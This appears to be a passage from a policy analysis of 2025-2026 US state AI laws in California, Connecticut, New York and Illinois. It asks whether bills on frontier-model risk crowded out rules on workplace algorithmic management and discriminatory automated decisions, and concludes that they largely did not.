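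Senators did not have to choose between the bills. Wiener voted for SB 7, and roll calls show that 25 of the 28 senators who passed it in September had voted in May for an early version of SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025). The other three have no recorded vote on that version. It dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, so its 37–0 result is not a fair measure of support for the final bill. But the votes do show that supporters of the labour bill weren't hostile to work on frontier models.

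It is harder to tell whether SB 53 took staff time in the governor's office away from SB 7. Encode said the governor's office helped shape SB 53's final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. If Newsom's staff had worked as hard on SB 7, they might have turned it into a bill he would sign. To show that SB 53 prevented this, someone would need to find out whether the unions asked for similar negotiations and whether his staff refused because they were busy.

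A year later the unions got most of what they wanted. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 947, a revised version of the bill he had vetoed. It bans employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies mainly on software, a person must corroborate its output and the worker must receive a notice afterwards, as Tobey and colleagues explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). Newsom also signed limits on software that reads workers' emotions and on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

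California's bills on frontier models and automated management thus followed the same course a year apart. In each case, Governor Newsom vetoed an ambitious bill, objected to its scope, and signed a revised version the next year. This looks more like his usual way of handling AI bills than like attention to one kind of risk crowding out attention to the other.

Politics also helped the unions. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed seven of them. He signed them in the same month that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic filled the news with talk of extinction. The legislature had already passed the bills, so the alarm can't have affected its votes, and it didn't stop Newsom from signing the seven.

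Workers had little protection before the new laws. Annette Bernhardt, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Berkeley, said employers had been using electronic monitoring and algorithmic management with "literally no rules of the road". She calls the package a breakthrough in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). By her account, this present harm had been badly neglected, whatever the reason.

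### Connecticut puts both subjects in one law

Connecticut's SB 5, enacted in 2026, contains rules on frontier developers, chatbots and children's safety, along with a "sandbox" in which companies can test AI products under relaxed rules. Brennen found that legislators took only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York frontier laws and left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. Engine's statement that SB 5 "regulates frontier model developers" therefore makes the frontier part sound bigger than it is. This also makes the law a weaker example than it appears on paper of how concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms can support each other.

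The law came after two failed attempts to pass a broad framework for high-risk AI. Senator James Maroney's 2025 bill, SB 2, originally included impact assessments and a right to appeal automated decisions. The version the Senate passed was mostly about transparency, and it did not become law. Industry groups elsewhere were fighting similar bills as "EU-style" regulation.

If anything replaced the missing discrimination rules in Connecticut, it was mostly work on other present harms rather than the frontier provisions. Chatbots and children's safety took up more of the bill than the one set of whistleblower protections for frontier AI. The broad framework on discrimination had also already failed twice.

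That may be true of other states as well. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan made a claim about crowding out when they wrote that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen in state capitols". Chatbot bills went from about nine labels in the 2025 study to about 100 bills in 2026, while frontier bills remained few. These figures show only that interest in chatbots rose as protection against discrimination collapsed, and the retreat from discrimination rules had begun the year before.

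Connecticut still addressed automated decisions in 2025, when it amended its privacy law to require companies to assess the impact of some automated decisions and to let people ask to review them. A count of only new AI frameworks would leave out this amendment.

### New York's Senate passes a discrimination bill twice

New York's S 1169, sponsored by Senator Kristen Gonzalez, would ban high-risk AI systems that discriminate, require independent audits and let people appeal decisions. The Senate passed it in both 2025 and 2026, but it did not become law in either year. In 2025 the legislature also passed the RAISE Act, which covers frontier AI. In 2026 its only remaining work on frontier AI was to bring RAISE into line with California's law.

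If RAISE had used up the time or goodwill that the discrimination bill needed, the bill should have done better in 2026, but it got no further. The Senate also passed it again after RAISE, which counts against the idea that senators thought a frontier law had dealt with AI. The comparison can't rule out a lasting effect on the Assembly, where the bill stopped, because members who lost interest in 2025 might not have regained it by 2026.

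Many other New York bills on biased decisions failed. Steptoe's tracker lists failed bills on lending software, tenant screening and discrimination by high-risk systems, but also on deepfakes, menu prices and books written with AI. Bills usually fail, and only 12% of the AI bills that states introduced in 2025 became law.

Illinois seems to support the critics' claim better. In 2026 it enacted SB 315, a demanding frontier law, while all seven of the Illinois consumer protection bills in Steptoe's tracker failed, including bills on companion chatbots and on prices based on surveillance of shoppers. But other frontier bills also failed, and Illinois had already restricted AI therapy in 2025. Even so, Illinois is the state most worth searching for evidence of displacement. Committee schedules would show whether SB 315 displaced hearings on the consumer bills, and the sponsors of those bills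 could say why they stalled.

### Goodwill and the number of firms

Newsom's record in 2025 gives little support to the idea that signing a frontier bill makes a governor less willing to annoy business again by signing one on hiring or firing. On the day he vetoed SB 7, he signed California's first law on companion chatbots and another that stops companies from arguing in their defense that an AI acted on its own, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025*. He also vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots that year. He was still signing AI bills that companies disliked, but not the broadest ones.

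A simpler explanation for the success of frontier bills is that they bind so few firms. SB 7 would have given every employer in California a reason to object, whereas SB 53 gave most of them none. The companies SB 53 did cover also had less reason to object than it might seem because, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the bill wrote into law commitments that developers such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed the bill only days before the final vote.

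This gives only limited support to defenders of extinction warnings. It suggests that frontier bills didn't pass at the expense of rules on present harms, but also that legislators could take credit for acting on AI while requiring little of anyone. In a statement, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), whose members include large technology firms, complained about broad definitions, complicated requirements and liability across state AI laws of every kind. Businesses with such complaints will fight hardest against the laws that affect the most businesses, and rules on ordinary hiring or lending software affect a great many.

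The number of firms can't be the whole explanation, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would also have covered only a few developers. SB 53 passed, but it imposed lighter duties and was supported by an expert report and a company it would regulate. SB 947 is the opposite exception, because it covers ordinary employers and still became law. The president of the national labour federation AFL-CIO said, in a statement from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), that opponents had spent millions of dollars to defeat the package. The unions could offer Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, something in return for his signature. No organisation of that size represents tenants and borrowers whom software wrongly rejects.
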